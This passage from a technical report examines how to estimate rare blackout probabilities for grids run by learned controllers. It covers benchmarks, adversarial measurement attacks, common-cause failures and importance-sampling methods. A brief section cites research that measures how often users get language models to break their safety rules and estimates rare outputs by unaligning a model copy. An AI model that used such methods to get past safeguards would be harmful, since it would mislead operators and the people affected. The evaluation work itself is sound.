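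Crude Monte Carlo is the best reference where it is feasible. It takes 100,000 runs at p = 10⁻³, so an analyst can lower the blackout size that defines the event until the event is that common, compare the two methods, and then raise the size again without changing anything else. This comparison catches programming mistakes and badly calculated weights. It can't confirm the answer at 10⁻⁶, because the largest blackouts may come from a mechanism that contributes almost nothing at 10⁻³. For small sets of outages, exhaustive testing is sometimes possible. Testing all 4.2 million pairs on the Polish grid would take about 19 days on one laptop, but there are about 4 billion triples.

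The sampling also has to cover everything that varies on a real grid. Dobson and Newman (2017), in *Cascading blackout overall structure and some implications for sampling and mitigation*, call for proper sampling from the various sources of uncertainty. Each experiment described here covers only some of these sources. Li and colleagues varied demand and renewable output but fixed the initial fault, while Rezaei and colleagues varied the initial outages but fixed demand for each estimate. An estimate that holds one of these constant is conditional on the value chosen, and a single operating point may be much safer or riskier than the average over a year.

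None of these checks covers errors in the simulator. A relative error of 10% describes how close the estimate is to the simulator's probability, which may be far from the real grid's. Rare events make this worse, because they usually require many failures in sequence. Suppose the true chance that an overloaded line trips is 0.04 and the simulator uses 0.03. The estimated probability of a blackout that needs two such trips is then too low by a factor of 1.8. For a blackout that needs ten, it is too low by a factor of about 18, and running more simulations would not reduce this error.

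## How learned grid controllers are tested and how they fail

The standard test bed for learned transmission controllers is Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, France's transmission grid operator. The best controller now keeps a small 14-bus grid running for about 98% of a simulated month on average. On 118-bus grids, even good controllers usually fail within a week. Neither figure can be used as a blackout probability, because a test ends as soon as any customer loses power and the simulated conditions are much harsher than normal operation.

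### What happens in an episode

Each test run, called an episode, covers a simulated week or month in steps of five minutes. Demand and generation follow synthetic records designed to look like real ones. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, describe what happens at each step:

1. Random events, such as weather damage, may disconnect lines.
2. The controller chooses an action.
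3. Scheduled maintenance may take further lines out of service.
4. The simulator solves the full alternating-current power flow. If the grid has failed, the episode ends.
5. Otherwise, the simulator trips any line that has been overloaded for too long.

The controller receives data on the output of each generator, the demand at each node, the loading of each line as a share of its limit, and which equipment connects to which busbar. It also receives the schedule of planned maintenance, but no advance notice of random events. On the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, these inputs total 4,295 numbers per step.

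Its possible actions are switching lines, moving equipment between busbars, redispatching generators, curtailing wind and solar output, and charging or discharging batteries. Most studies allow only some of these. Switching alone offers a huge choice. If a substation has two busbars and n pieces of equipment, the number of ways to rearrange it is

2^(n−1) − 1

because each piece can go on either busbar, swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and one arrangement is already in place. Seven pieces give 63 options and 17 give 65,535. The full menu for a 118-bus grid has more than 73,000 actions.

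*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a line trips after three consecutive steps, or 15 minutes, above its limit. The MARL2Grid-TR paper gives the threshold as "more than three" steps, which would be 20 minutes. Either rule gives the controller several chances to act before a line trips, whereas the simulators described earlier trip a line the moment it exceeds its limit.

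Many test grids also include an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning to represent storms, faults or attacks. The controller can't reconnect these lines for several steps. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses a 118-bus environment where the opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each of three areas.

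Hassouna and colleagues write that an episode ends immediately if a load or generator is disconnected, if part of the grid becomes an island, or if the power flow calculation finds no solution. The MARL2Grid-TR paper gives a similar rule, under which unmet demand or islanding ends the episode. The test therefore records when a failure begins but not how large the blackout becomes. Such episodes provide no information about q(x), the term in the earlier formula for λ(x) that represents the chance that a failure grows beyond a given size.

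The rule also penalises load shedding, the most useful emergency action. Shedding 10 MW saved the rest of the three-line city, but in Grid2Op it would end the episode, so the controller would get no credit for preventing the larger blackout. Losing a single generator also ends the episode, although the N-1 rule requires real grids to survive such a loss.

Unlike the DC simulators, Grid2Op includes voltage, but it omits fast transients and the details of protection equipment. The decisive part of the Iberian blackout, from the first loss of generation in Granada to the disconnection from France and Morocco, took 24 seconds, less than a tenth of one Grid2Op step.

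### The competitions

RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, which ran every year from 2019 to 2023. The first edition used a 14-bus grid and allowed only switching. Later editions added an opponent, larger grids and more renewable generation. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trace how the winning methods changed. The 2022 winner planned ahead by searching possible sequences of actions, and the leading entries in 2023 combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. Programs without reinforcement learning have finished in the top three several times.

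The successful entries usually combine a neural network with fixed rules and a search over possible actions. Typically a rule keeps the controller idle until some line passes a threshold, often between 90% and 98% of its limit. The network then proposes actions, and the program simulates the most promising ones before choosing. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the search and the rules may contribute more "intelligence" than the learned policy.

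An estimated failure probability applies to a learned controller together with the rules around it. Changing only the idle rule can greatly raise or lower survival. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), adding an idle rule raised a controller's survival on the 14-bus grid from 74% to 99% of a month. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, which divided the same grid among several controllers, a similar rule cut survival from about 84% to about 20%. *MARL2Grid-TR* suggests that the rule left the controllers too few opportunities to learn how to coordinate.

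### The strongest recent results

The RL2Grid study trained several standard algorithms on month-long episodes, with five training runs for each. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps, usually did best. It reached the 99% just mentioned, but on a 118-bus grid with an opponent it survived only 4% of the month, or 28% with a rule that also restored the original layout in quiet periods. These figures come from the end of training rather than a separate test. They also use the easiest menu, 50 actions that the researchers chose because the grid tended to survive them.

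MARL2Grid-TR gives each controller its own part of the grid. On two years of test data for the 14-bus grid, the best group of switching controllers survived 79% of a 28-day episode on average, compared with 18% for doing nothing. On the 118-bus grid the switching controllers failed, and the researchers noticed that actions that relieved lines locally often overloaded distant ones. Redispatch worked better there, with a single PPO controller that saw the whole grid surviving 67% of a week, compared with 29% for doing nothing.

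Zetto and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind developed for board games. When a line passes 98% of its limit, their controller simulates up to 250 possible continuations, building a tree of actions and their consequences. The network learns to choose the first action of whichever branch survives longest. The researchers had 1,004 episodes of 28 days on the 14-bus grid and held back about a tenth for testing. The controller survived 98.43% of an episode on average, compared with 91.80% for a strong PPO controller and 10.5% for doing nothing. The 98.43% is slightly inflated because it averages the best point in each of four training runs. It is also unclear whether these results come from the held-out episodes, because the paper's text describes them that way but the caption of the results table calls them training episodes.

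Hassouna and colleagues trained their controller to imitate an expert program. Whenever a line exceeds 90% of its limit, the expert simulates each of about 2,000 switching actions one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the busiest line least loaded. An ordinary imitation learner copies only that choice. Theirs learns a weight for every action a:

weight(a) = exp(−ρ(a)/0.01) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

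where ρ(a) is the loading of the busiest line after the action. If three actions would leave that line at 85%, 86% and 90% of its limit, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The controller therefore learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first.

The learned controller was tested on 52 one-week episodes on the 118-bus grid, repeated with 20 random seeds. The best version, which also simulated the loss of each line before choosing an action, kept the grid running for a median of 1,299 steps, or 4.5 days, compared with 1,014 steps for the expert it learned from and 229 when no action was taken. This version's competition score was 44, where completing every episode would score 80.

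Dogoulis and Cordy trained a network to predict how dangerous each action would be and used its predictions to narrow the choice of actions. They tested their controller on five unseen one-week episodes per grid. It completed all five on the 14-bus grid but survived for only 22% of the time on the 118-bus grid, where a controller adapted from a 2023 competition winner survived for 36%.

| Study | Grid | Episodes | Best survival | Baseline |
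|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL2Grid | 14 buses | end of training, one month each | 99% | 74% (no idle rule) |
| RL2Grid | 118 buses | end of training, one month each | 28% | 4% (no added rules) |
| MARL2Grid-TR | 14 buses | two years of test data, 28 days each | 79% | 18% (do nothing) |
| MARL2Grid-TR | 118 buses | two years of test data, one week each | 67% | 29% (do nothing) |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 buses | about 100, 28 days each | 98% | 10.5% (do nothing) |
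| Hassouna and colleagues | 118 buses | 52 × 20 seeds, one week each | 64% (median) | 11% (do nothing) |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 buses | 5, one week each | 36% | 6% (PPO) |

The rows aren't comparable because the studies use different actions, opponents and demand records. But performance also drops between 14 and 118 buses within single studies. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

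A survival rate is the average share of an episode that the controller completes, so 98.43% does not mean that 1.57% of episodes failed. Zetto and colleagues report an average of 7,937 steps out of 8,064, with a standard deviation of 515. If only 1 or 2% of episodes had failed, each would have had to fail very early to produce that average, and the standard deviation would have been larger. At least about 6% of episodes must therefore have ended early.

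These test results can't be converted directly into a failure rate for a real grid. The 14-bus grid fails after about three days on average if the controller does nothing, so these are stress tests rather than samples of ordinary operation. Some failures may be unavoidable. Hassouna and colleagues excluded one line from their checks because earlier research had found that losing it always starts a cascade within three steps. None of the comparisons includes a human dispatcher, so they can't show whether a controller would do better or worse than current operation.

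In tests, controllers that simulate actions before choosing plan with the same simulator that scores them, so their model of the grid's physics is exactly right. In a real control room, the model would contain errors, and the controller would sometimes choose an action that works only in the simulator.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller trained on and those it operates in. A new solar farm, a large data centre or an unusual heatwave could cause it.

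A modest shift in operating conditions can greatly change the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a controller fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary weeks and 1 of 10 heatwave weeks. If heatwaves make up 1 week in 1,000, as in its training data, the overall probability of failure is about 0.0002 per week. If they make up 1 week in 50, the same controller's probability of failure is about 0.0021 per week, about ten times higher.

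The benchmarks hardly test controllers under distribution shift. Zetto and colleagues, like Dogoulis and Cordy, tested on episodes held back from the same collection they used for training, which shows only whether a controller can handle new weeks of the same kind. The 118-bus redispatch controllers in MARL2Grid-TR come closer to a test of shift, because they were trained only on data from February, when conditions are harder, and then tested on two years of data. But there was no controller trained on the whole year for comparison, so the effect of the shift is unknown. Dogoulis and Cordy warn that controllers with a fixed menu of actions may miss useful ones under distribution shift, but they don't measure how often.

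The most serious distribution shift may come from the cascade itself, because several outages can put the grid in a state that was rare or absent in the controller's training. Grid2Op makes this worse by ending each episode at the first lost load. A controller trained there is never trained on a grid that has already lost some customers, yet its decisions at that point could determine whether the blackout stays small.

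The imitation controller has a similar gap. Hassouna and colleagues excluded from its training data any state in which no action could relieve the overload at the next step. The standard version takes the first action on its ranked list that the simulator predicts will bring every line below 90% of its limit, and does nothing if there is no such action. It would therefore reject an action that cut a line's load from 130% to 95% of its limit, even though that would keep the line from tripping. The rule is probably harmless in most weeks, but it applies in the emergencies that can lead to large blackouts.

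Software faults unrelated to learning can also cause failures under unusual conditions. Hassouna and colleagues found that when a line was out of service, Grid2Op rejected all of the controller's actions at the substations on either end of it. A large substation can account for much of the controller's available actions, so a single outage could remove many of them when the controller needed them. Fixing the problem raised an earlier competition-style controller's average score from 37.1 to 39.4 without retraining.

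### Small changes in input and bad measurements

A controller that picks one action from a list can change its decision abruptly. In the example with three actions, the best one leaves the busiest line at 85% and the next best leaves it at 86%. An error of slightly more than one percentage point in either prediction would reverse the order. Both actions relieve the line, but they leave the grid in different layouts, and one layout may be much more vulnerable to the next fault.

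The idle rule creates another abrupt change. A controller with a 90% threshold does nothing when a line is at 89.9% of its limit, but may rearrange a substation at 90.1%. If a flow sensor wrongly reads zero, a controller that relies on it may detect no problem until the line trips.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured the effect of bad measurements on a learned switching controller for the 14-bus grid. They ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps and changed only what the controller saw, leaving the grid itself untouched. They compared three kinds of corruption:

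- Random errors, to imitate faulty sensors. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, a new error affected one measurement of generation, demand or line flow. One error in five set the value to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Errors lasted 30 minutes on average.
- Small calculated changes of up to 10% to every measurement at every step, chosen to make the controller's best action look worse. The study cites earlier work that found that standard grid software can't detect changes of this size.
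- A learned attacker, which reinforcement learning had trained to choose when and how to interfere. It could replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that pushed the controller towards a particular action.

| Corruption | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Performance relative to clean measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Random, new error in 20% of steps | 6 | survival about 95% |
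| Random, new error in every step | 34 | reward, survival or both below 90% |
| Small calculated changes | 2 | reward and survival above 90% |
| Learned attacker | 53 | reward and survival below 30% |

The controller handled ordinary sensor errors fairly well. When a new error began at every step and errors lasted six steps on average, about six measurements were wrong at any time, but the controller's performance did not collapse. The small calculated changes rarely altered its decisions, which is some evidence against the worry that any tiny disturbance will make a controller behave erratically. But the count of changed decisions may be misleadingly low, because controllers of this type do nothing most of the time.

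The learned attacker changed only about 1.6 times as many actions as the heaviest random errors, but it did far more damage. This suggests that the damage depends much more on which decisions go wrong, and when, than on how many. A test with random errors could easily miss the few combinations that cause a failure. The probability of accidental failures depends on how often natural errors produce those combinations, which Tjhay and colleagues did not set out to measure.

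The attacker's result may also overstate the danger. A simple plausibility check could catch a measurement that suddenly became zero or enormous, and the reported figures don't separate those crude changes from the subtle ones. The result for random errors may understate the danger, because those errors affect one measurement at a time, while a failed communication link could corrupt every measurement from a substation at once.

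Measurement errors could become more dangerous if designers give a controller fewer types of measurement. Zetto and colleagues found that a controller given only line loadings learned faster and more reliably than one given every available measurement, and reached about the same peak survival. Using only line loadings is sensible for a benchmark in which overloaded lines are the main threat, but such a controller would have no direct information about a voltage rise like the one in Iberia.

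### The same error in many places

Human dispatchers in different control centres make different mistakes. If those centres all used copies of one trained model, a flaw in the model could cause errors at all of them at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose ten control centres each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error during a difficult hour, and that the grid can tolerate two such errors but not three. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly three is about

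120 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.00000012

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three centres out of ten. The chance of more than three is negligible. Now suppose that the centres use the same model and that 10% of its errors come from a shared flaw that affects all ten at the same time. The chance of at least three errors is then about 0.0001, more than 800 times higher. Testing one centre alone would give the same error rate in both cases.

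The 10% figure is invented, and the benchmarks described here don't measure it. Copies of a model receive different local measurements, so many of their errors wouldn't coincide. Errors are most likely to coincide when the inputs are similar everywhere, as in a regional heatwave or after a faulty software update.

Different controllers can also cause trouble without sharing a flaw. The RAND result mentioned earlier appears to come from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. In its model, generators choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs low, while aggregators choose how much demand to serve and earn revenue from it. All of them pay a large penalty if production and consumption don't match. Welfare is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators'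 costs and the penalty.

In each iteration, the model picks one player at random to reconsider its choice. The probability that it chooses action a is proportional to

exp(T × payoff of a)

so players usually pick a good action but occasionally pick a bad one, and a larger T makes bad choices rarer. Players with AI can choose from every possible action, while those without it can only make small changes to what they are already doing.

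The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each kind, and also to six generators or six aggregators alone. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 iterations for each case. With three AI users of each kind, welfare rose quickly and stayed high. At about six of each, some simulations fell into a much worse state and did not recover, and this happened more often with ten and twelve. The paper is inconsistent about where these failures start, since one passage describes six of each as stable. On the model's scale, the good outcome was around −15,000 and the bad one around −4.5 million.

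RAND elsewhere attributed this to confusion among operators without AI, but the working paper gives a different explanation. A player with AI can make a very large change, so its occasional bad choice can be too big for the others to correct. Players without AI can make only small mistakes, and they also dampen the effects of others' mistakes.

The result therefore depends more on the size of the permitted actions than on anything specific to machine learning. The same study also modelled AI as faster decisions, more reliable communication and a higher chance of picking the best action, and none of these caused a similar decline. A real controller might make large bad choices less often than the model assumes.

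The study measures economic welfare, not blackouts. Its model has no lines that overload and trip, so it can't produce a cascade, and Tapia and colleagues leave common-cause failures to future research. They describe the work as exploratory, and RAND published it without formal peer review. They also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The study is best read as a reason to test many controllers together, not as an estimate of how many a real grid could safely have.

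In another test, restricting players with AI to small changes while letting them keep their other advantages prevented the collapse. Welfare settled at around −970,000, still much worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

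## Applying rare-event estimation to a learned controller

The benchmarks measure how long a controller keeps a stressed grid running, whereas a utility would want the probability of a large blackout in ordinary operation. Importance sampling, splitting and subset simulation can estimate that probability with a learned controller in the simulation, without changes to their formulas. Ensuring that the sampling covers every way the controller can fail is harder. A neural network can choose a harmful action while the grid looks healthy, and sampling guided by line loadings will usually miss such failures.

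### Why the estimators still work

Once a policy's weights are fixed, it is another rule for calculating the grid's next state. Weather and faults occur at random, the policy responds, and the simulator calculates the new power flows. The probability that a simulated day ends in a blackout larger than x is therefore a fixed number, which crude Monte Carlo would estimate accurately given enough time.

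Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, set this out formally. They count the controller's response as part of the simulator and treat only the disturbances as random inputs. Let f(d | s) be the real probability of disturbance d when the grid is in state s, and g(d | s) its probability in the modified simulation. The importance-sampling weight of a run is then

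w = product over all steps of f(d | s) / g(d | s)

The policy does not appear in this formula, so the analyst has to run the policy but doesn't have to understand how it works. The same is true of a policy that picks its actions at random, as long as the modified simulation doesn't change how it picks them.

Random Chemistry carries over less well to a learned controller because it assumes that adding an outage to a dangerous set leaves the blackout about the same size. A third outage may change which action the policy picks, and the new action may stop the cascade. An analyst would have to test the assumption again for each policy.

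### The procedure

1. Fix the event, for example more than 10,000 MW of load shed within one simulated day. The simulation has to continue after the first customer loses power, which standard Grid2Op episodes do not.
2. Freeze the policy together with its idle rule, its search program and any other software around it.
3. Give weather, demand and faults their real-world probabilities, including the tendency of storms to take out several lines at once. The attack rate of a benchmark's opponent is not a fault rate.
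4. Choose a level function for splitting, or modified probabilities for importance sampling.
5. For splitting, save the state of both the simulator and the policy whenever a run reaches a level.
6. Copy or reweight the runs, and calculate the probability p.
7. Repeat everything with new random numbers and with a different level function. Then replace the controller with a model of present operation and estimate p again.

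If the simulated days reflect the mix of days in a year, the yearly rate is about 365p. The difference between the two rates from step 7 is Δλ(x), the quantity that matters for a decision.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Grid2Op trips a line only after a sustained overload, so the saved state has to include how long each line has been overloaded. A copy that restarts this count gives the controller up to 15 extra minutes to act. Some policies also have a memory, a timer or a half-finished sequence of actions. The saved state has to include these too, or the estimate will be for a different controller.

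Splitting may also reduce computing time by less than it reduces the number of runs. Most of its runs are of dangerous days, which take longer to simulate than quiet ones if the controller searches ahead only when a line nears its limit, as that of Zetto and colleagues does.

### Why copies need fresh randomness

Many learned controllers are deterministic when deployed, so two copies of a run with the same demand record and random seed will follow the same path.

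Suppose a study uses six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and starts with 5,400 runs. About 540 of them reach the first level. Copying each of these ten times makes about 5,400 runs again, but if the copies evolve identically, there are still only about 540 distinct runs. About 54 of those reach the second level, about five reach the third, and almost certainly none reaches the sixth. The estimate is exactly what crude Monte Carlo would have given with the original 5,400 runs, but it takes several times as much computing.

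Each copy therefore needs new random numbers for everything that has not happened yet, such as demand swings, further faults, and whether an overloaded line trips. These draws must be consistent with the past, so a copy saved during a storm has to continue that storm. Adding random noise to the policy's actions would also make the copies diverge, but the estimate would then be the failure probability of a noisier controller.

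Little randomness may remain late in a fast cascade, so simulations restarted from that point may barely differ. Subset simulation avoids this problem by rerunning each day from the start with slightly different inputs. However, a small change in inputs can switch a learned controller to another action and turn a disastrous day into a harmless one. The method then rejects many of its new samples and explores slowly.

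### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Sampling is much more efficient if the analyst can predict which days are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a second network, a failure predictor, to estimate r(x), the probability that an agent fails when a run starts from conditions x. For a grid, x might include the weather forecast, expected demand and planned maintenance.

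A good agent provides few failures to learn from. One agent the researchers studied failed about once in 110,000 runs after training on 300,000 runs, so collecting enough failures from the finished agent would have taken much longer than training it. They instead used failures that earlier, weaker versions of the agent had already produced during training.

To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions and runs only the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the probability of failure, it uses importance sampling and accepts each starting condition x with probability √r(x), where r(x) is the predicted risk. It uses the square root because the same starting condition sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. If x has probability f(x) in reality and g(x) in the sample, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of f(x)²r(x)/g(x) over all starting conditions,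 which is smallest when g(x) is proportional to f(x)√r(x). A starting condition with 100 times the usual risk should therefore appear 10 times as often in the sample as it does in reality.

The method was tested on a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

| Goal | Task | Crude Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
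| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the probability | Driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Estimate the probability | Humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. Estimation gains much less than search because it has to sample every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

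The gain on a grid would depend on how much the starting conditions reveal. From the variance formula, the largest possible gain for a small p is

p / (average of √r(x))²

The gain is a factor of 1,000 if all the risk is spread evenly over one day in 1,000, and a factor of 10 if it is spread evenly over one day in ten. There is no gain if every day is equally risky. If a blackout depends mainly on which lines happen to fail in the afternoon, the predictor would have little useful information in the morning.

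The method also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. The predictor only has to get the relative risks right, so one that doubles every risk works as well as an accurate one. But an early grid controller may fail mostly by letting lines overload, while the finished one prevents overloads and fails through its own switching. A predictor trained on the early controller's failures would then favour the wrong days. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike.

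Replaying old failures can give false reassurance. In one comparison, the researchers reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found a new failure quickly, but it found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those particular cases and still failed in others. A utility that tests a new controller only on past blackouts could miss its remaining failures in the same way.

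They also argue that their accurate estimates show good coverage of the possible failures. This is convincing for these two tasks because they had reference values from 5 million and 20 million crude runs. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, there would be no such reference values, and a predictor that missed some failures could still give stable results.

### Changing the disturbances step by step

Since much of what goes wrong on a grid happens during the day, an analyst would also want to make later faults more common. The method of Corso and colleagues learns modified probabilities that depend on the current state. If each disturbance fully determines what happens next, the ideal choice is

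g(d | s) = f(d | s) × (failure probability after d) / (failure probability before d)

If the chance of a large blackout is 10⁻⁶ and losing a certain line would raise it to 10⁻⁴, the simulation should make that loss 100 times as common. The same loss on a lightly loaded night might need no increase. Nobody knows these blackout probabilities in advance, so one of the two algorithms learns to estimate them during sampling. The other directly shifts the sampling towards disturbances that have led to large blackouts or come close.

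The test used a pendulum balanced upright by a hand-written controller, not a trained one, against random pushes over 20 steps. It fell in about 1 run in 40,000 with one type of push and 1 in 51,000 with another. With 50,000 runs, the average error in the estimated probability of a fall was about 100% for crude Monte Carlo, between 25% and 62% for an ordinary cross-entropy method, and 10 to 11% for the best versions of the new method. The reference values used to measure these errors are themselves uncertain by about 10%, because they came from 5 million crude Monte Carlo runs with only about 100 falls.

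The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. In one set of tests, the direct algorithm learned only one side and underestimated the true risk by about half. Over ten repeats, the average error was 51% with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so repeating the procedure did not reveal the problem. Learning two sets of modified probabilities at once solved it. However, a pendulum is known to have two ways to fall, and nobody has a comparable count of the ways a grid controller can fail.

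Both algorithms failed in early experiments with many disturbances at each step, which is a serious limitation for a grid with hundreds of lines. Long runs are another difficulty. Suppose that the changes are slight, so that the logarithm of each step's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the steps are independent. The effective sample size is then about exp(−0.0025T) times the number of runs:

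| Length of run | Steps (T) | Effective share of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum test | 20 | 95% |
| One Grid2Op day | 288 | 49% |
| Four Grid2Op weeks | 8,064 | about 2 in a billion |

An analyst can reduce this loss by simulating shorter periods, or by changing the probabilities only at a few critical moments.

Modified probabilities can also fit the failures well and still give an estimate with infinite variance. For normally distributed inputs, *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance is finite if every component of the modified distribution has more than half the variance of the original. If forecast errors in demand have a standard deviation of 5%, the modified ones should therefore have a standard deviation above about 3.5%. Below that, extreme days can receive enormous weights, and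 a study that happens to include none of them will look stable. The variance can still be large when the condition is met, as the paper stresses.

### A guaranteed upper limit

An estimate with a small estimated error can still miss a kind of failure, so a utility might prefer an upper limit on the failure probability that holds even then. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive such a limit in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They start with a set of conditions that a simplified model classes as safe and test it with a more detailed simulator. For a grid, this could mean testing states classed as secure using DC power flow in a full AC simulation with the learned controller.

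Their method draws a share a of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No run can then have a weight above 1/(1 − a). With confidence 1 − β, the true probability satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − a)]

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The tests involved a car braking behind another car and a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Neither controller was learned, and failures were fairly common, at about 0.8% for the car and 1.4% for the drone. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from a standard calculation on ordinary runs.

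The guarantee requires many runs at low probabilities. With a = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the last term is about 10/N, so certifying a probability below 10⁻⁶ takes more than 10 million runs even if none of them fails, compared with 32,400 for the idealised six-stage splitting study. This many runs are needed because the limit has to hold even if important failures lie outside the targeted region, where only the ordinary runs can detect them. Using fewer runs requires assuming that the important kinds of failure have already been found.

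### Controllers built on language models

A controller that uses a language model to choose commands adds another source of randomness. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a calculated probability distribution, so the same grid state can lead to a safe command on one run and a harmful one on another.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of rare outputs by importance sampling. They slightly change the weights of a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common, then weight each sampled output by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, so that it doesn't produce the event in only a few unnatural ways. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times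 as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, including the compute used to train the copy.

The tests covered more than 300 events on two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. In most tests, the event was that a particular token appeared in a text of up to 50 tokens. Others required several tokens, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane, and none involved commands to equipment. The accuracy was modest by the standards of the grid methods. With 128 samples, estimates below 10⁻⁷ had a 95th-percentile error averaging 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Each test used a fixed prompt, whereas a grid controller would receive new measurements every few minutes. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a utility that rents a model from a vendor may not have.

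*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation with a different level function, a score that measures how close a network's internal representation of a case lies to those of known failures. On misread handwritten digits, the error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a conventional score. The paper also estimates how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. These estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true accuracy is unknown. The low rates in this test also came from multiplying a fairly high attack success rate, 5 to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers.

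A learned score could suit a grid controller whose failures nobody can describe in advance. But training the score requires labelled examples of failure, and a good controller would produce very few. The score would also detect only the kinds of failure in those examples.

### A failure that line loading does not reveal

Suppose a learned controller can cause a large blackout in two ways. With probability 10⁻⁶ per day, line loading builds up until a cascade begins. With probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ per day, the controller takes a single bad action on a healthy grid, such as splitting a substation so that a region is immediately cut off. The true probability of a large blackout is therefore 4 × 10⁻⁶ per day, or about one in 700 years.

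An analyst runs the six-stage splitting study from earlier, with 5,400 runs per stage and line loading as the level function. The bad action occurs only on a healthy grid, so the only runs that can contain it are those in the first stage, before line loadings have risen. The expected number of bad actions is

5,400 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.016

About 98 in 100 studies therefore contain none. They estimate a probability near 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the true value, with a reported error of about 10%. From such an estimate, the utility would expect one large blackout in about 2,700 years.

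In the other roughly two studies, one run contains the bad action and passes all six levels at once. That run alone adds 1/5,400 to the estimate, which makes the estimate about 46 times the true value. An analyst might well dismiss such a result as a software error.

Ten repeats would still have an 85% chance of missing the bad action, and more levels would not help, since this failure has no intermediate stage at which to copy a run. Uesato and colleagues suggest running crude Monte Carlo alongside the faster method, which at most doubles the computation. In this example, crude Monte Carlo would need about a million simulated days to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad action at least once.

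A better approach is to include the policy's decisions in the level function. For a sample of ordinary grid states, the analyst can simulate every action available to the controller and record which ones would cause a large blackout. Many controllers score each possible action before choosing, so the gap in score between the chosen action and the highest-scoring harmful one measures how close the controller came to causing a blackout. Splitting on that gap would copy the runs in which the controller nearly chose a harmful action.

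If the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the analyst can also add up the probabilities of the harmful actions instead of waiting for one to occur. Yang and colleagues obtained their reference values similarly, by summing the probabilities of the rare token at each position. The bad action in this example has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per decision. A few thousand simulated days could be enough to measure this probability if it is spread thinly over many states. But if the policy chooses the action with certainty in a few very rare states, the sampling still has to find those states.

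These remedies work for harmful actions the analyst thought to look for. Testing actions one at a time would miss a blackout that occurs only after three individually harmless actions in a row.

### Extrapolating from simulated losses

The extreme-value methods used on blackout records also work on simulated losses. An analyst could simulate the grid under the controller, fit a Pareto tail to the load shed in moderately large blackouts, and extrapolate to larger ones. Simulation supplies far more data than the 102 western blackouts. With 10,000 independent losses above the threshold and α near 1, the standard error of α is 0.01. An error of that size changes the estimated rate of losses 100 times the threshold by less than 5%.

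Copies made by splitting are not independent, so applying the usual formula to them would underestimate the error. The fit also needs to include the weights of importance-sampling runs.

More data can't justify the assumption that huge blackouts come from the same process as moderate ones. Suppose ordinary cascades above 1,000 MW occur once a year under the controller, with α = 1.5. The fitted line then implies a 100,000 MW blackout once in 1,000 years. Suppose the controller also blacks out the whole 100,000 MW grid through a bad action once in 100 years. The true rate of total blackouts is then about 11 times the fitted rate. But a 50-year simulation has about a 60% chance of containing no bad action, in which case the line would fit the simulated blackouts very well.

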